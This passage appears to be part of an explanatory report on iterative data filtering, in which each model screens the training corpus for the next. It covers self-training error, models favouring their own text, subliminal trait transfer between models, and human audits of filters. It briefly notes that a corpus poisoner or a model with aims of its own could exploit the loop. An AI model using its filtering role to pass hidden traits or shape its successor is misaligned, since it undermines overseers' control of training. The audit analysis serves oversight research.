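In the medical experiment from the previous section, Rathi and Radford found that filtered models could distinguish medical words from other words almost as well as unfiltered models could, and the gap narrowed as models grew. But the filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. This fits their suggestion that a filtered model mainly recognizes what is missing from its training data, which doesn't help it tell two unfamiliar subjects apart.

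Safety filters often need the second kind of distinction, such as telling a threat from a news report that quotes it. If both are unfamiliar to the model, it might delete both or keep both. Rathi and Radford saw something similar when they trained models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with whole medical documents removed, the kind of deletion Young proposes, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

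The experiments suggest that a few rounds of careful filtering would weaken a model's recognition of harm only slightly, and that strict filtering would weaken it more. In the example with 10,000 harmful documents, if the share of recognizable harm that the model catches fell from 80% to 70% and then 60% over the three rounds, the loop would leave 2,192 harmful documents instead of 2,064. The 2,000 that the model never recognized would still be the main problem.

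### Learning from earlier verdicts

If every model in the loop learns to judge documents from the same human labels, only the corpus changes between rounds. But a developer may be tempted to use self-training, in which each new model learns from the previous model's judgments, because those judgments are free and cover every document.

Self-training can help at first and do harm later. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) study this mathematically in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of measurements. The first model learns from labels with random errors, and each later model learns only from its predecessor's predictions on new examples. They assume there are more unknown weights than examples, so no model can reproduce its predecessor exactly and each one loses some information.

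In their simplest case, the total error has two parts. One comes from random errors and shrinks with each round. The other comes from forgetting the real pattern and grows. After t rounds of self-training, the second part is

r²s × (1 − (s / (s + τ))ᵗ⁺¹)²

Here r is the size of the true pattern, s measures how strongly the pattern stands out in the data, and τ is one less than the ratio of unknowns to examples. The table uses r = 1, s = 25, τ = 1 and random errors with a variance of 4.

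| Rounds of self-training | Error from randomness | Error from forgetting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.04 | 0.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.14 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 3.07 | 3.11 |

Three rounds are best in this example. If the loop ran forever, the total would approach 25, the error of a model that had learned nothing. Stronger patterns last longer, so the patterns for common and obvious kinds of harm would probably last more rounds than those for rare ones. But safety classifiers are much more complicated than linear regression, so the numbers don't show how many rounds a real project could run.

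The theory also assumes that the errors in the first labels are random. If the errors are consistent, self-training can make them worse from the start. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this happens when a model answers a question many times and treats its most common answer as correct. If that answer is wrong, training makes the model give it more often, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

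Practical results vary with the task and the amount of training. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), a model repeatedly labelled features of speech, such as emphasis, and learned from its own labels. Its F1 score in one test fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 when it made 50 passes through the data between rounds of labelling. Results were much more stable with ten passes. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that a small model became less accurate when trained on answers it had given consistently, possibly because the answers were so similar that they reinforced early mistakes.

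Wrong labels don't always make results worse. *MILES* (2026) collected reusable instructions from a model's confident answers to math competition problems. Leaving out the wrong answers made no measurable difference, perhaps because a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain correct steps. A label of "harmful" or "safe" has no steps to reuse, so this result is weaker evidence that a filter can tolerate wrong labels.

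### Familiar text and hidden traits

The model may also misjudge text written by itself or a closely related model, which is now common on the web. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own writing from other text better than chance. Models that were better at this also showed a stronger preference for their own writing. The study tested judgments of summary quality, so it doesn't show that a model would overlook harmful text because it had written it. A project could easily check this by having people label harmful pages written by several models, then comparing how many of each model's pages the filter missed.

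Models can also misjudge text about topics that are new to them. Nicolicioiu and colleagues mention that OpenAI's CLIP has trouble with subjects that appeared after its training, such as Covid-19 and the game Wordle. This is less of a problem in Young's loop, because the first model was trained on every document it judges. Later models aren't trained on the documents that earlier ones removed, but they don't have to judge those documents. The problem would return if a developer used the final model to filter a new crawl.

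Reading the documents may not reveal everything that a model can learn from them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated. In one example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, in which a human auditor would have found nothing wrong. After they fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, it named cats as its favorite animal more often.

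Researchers disagree about how far this effect extends. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters.

It also depended heavily on the instructions that came before each question. In one test, the student was Qwen, the trait was a love of wolves, and the instructions used during fine-tuning identified the model as ChatGPT. With the same instructions, 97.9% of its answers to questions about animals mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. With instructions that identified it as Qwen, only 0.9% did.

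If Nief and colleagues are right, subliminal learning should be a minor concern for pretraining, which changes all of a model's parameters. But they mostly studied small open models. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method isn't public. Neither study tested Young's loop, in which a model selects documents but doesn't write them. A model probably has much less opportunity to pass on a trait by choosing whether to keep a page than by writing it.

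Someone who poisoned the corpus, or a model with aims of its own, could exploit any of these weaknesses, because each model filters the training data for the next.

### A different model as judge

A developer can reduce most of these risks by using a different model to filter the documents. In the example above, three more rounds with the same kind of model would lower the number of harmful documents from 2,064 to about 2,001. Suppose that a different model can recognize half of the 2,000 documents the first model can't, as well as the other 64, and catches 80% of the harmful documents it can recognize. One pass with that model would leave about 1,213.

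*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, warns that a classifier that misses a kind of content in a live product will miss it in training data too. It suggests using a larger, slower model for training data, where speed matters less. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a separate program to check a model's reasoning, because a model's confidence in its own answers can be unstable and too high.

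Meta used Llama 2 to label web documents for quality, then trained fast classifiers on those labels to help select text for Llama 3, released in 2024. This shows that one generation of models can usefully filter data for the next, but the example covers only one such step, and the labels were for quality rather than safety.

An older model from the same company is also not a very independent judge. Even models from different companies learn from many of the same web pages, and some learn from each other's labels, so they may share blind spots. HarmFormer repeated GPT-4o's mistakes on news reports because it was trained on GPT-4o's labels. When two judges disagree, as they did on most of the severe flags in the Synthetic Persona audit, people can read the documents and decide which is right, but they have no reason to check a harmful document that both judges passed.

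### Human test sets and audits in every round

A fixed set of documents with human labels would show whether the judges are getting worse. The developer would keep the set out of every training corpus and test each new judge on it. With 300 harmful documents in the set, the developer would usually notice a fall in recall from 80% to 70%. The set should also include harmless documents that are easily mistaken for harmful ones, such as news reports and medical advice, to show whether the filter is becoming too strict.

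A fixed test set can only test for kinds of harm that somebody thought to include, so the loop also needs an audit of a fresh random sample of the documents it keeps.

The audit can also correct the model's own estimate of how many harmful documents are left. *ABC-Align* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference, which compares a model's labels with human labels on a small sample and uses the difference to correct the model's labels elsewhere. After three rounds in the example, another pass would flag about 51 of the remaining 992,000 documents, or 0.005%. Suppose people find six harmful documents in a random sample of 3,000 and the model passed all six. The correction is 6 / 3,000, or 0.2%, which raises the estimate from 51 documents to about 2,035.

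The true number is 2,064, but the estimate would rarely be this close, because it depends almost entirely on six documents. The 95% interval runs from roughly 700 to 4,300, which still excludes the 80 that the formula predicts. If the sample contained no harmful documents, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about 1,000.

The documents the filter removed need an audit too. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examines several filters using 72,659 sentences that at least one of them flagged and 257,210 that none did. Looking at both groups is sensible, but the unflagged sentences came from the same documents as the flagged ones, so they can't show what the filters miss in the rest of a corpus. To audit Young's loop, people would read random samples from the whole kept corpus and from each round's deletions.

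The deletions would also help a developer decide when to stop. Suppose that each round in the example wrongly removes 0.1% of the harmless documents, and that the mistakes differ from round to round:

| Round | Harmful documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,400 | 990 | 87% |
| 2 | 1,280 | 989 | 56% |
| 3 | 256 | 988 | 21% |

Reading 100 random deletions from each round would show this decline. By the third round, the filter is mostly removing harmless text, although more than 2,000 harmful documents remain, so the next training run would be better used on a different judge.

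In this small corpus, annotators could read all 1,244 documents removed in the third round and restore the harmless ones, which would take about 62 hours with three labels per document. In a corpus of a billion documents, the same round would remove more than a million. People could then check only a sample, and restore the documents on any subject where most of the sampled deletions were mistakes.
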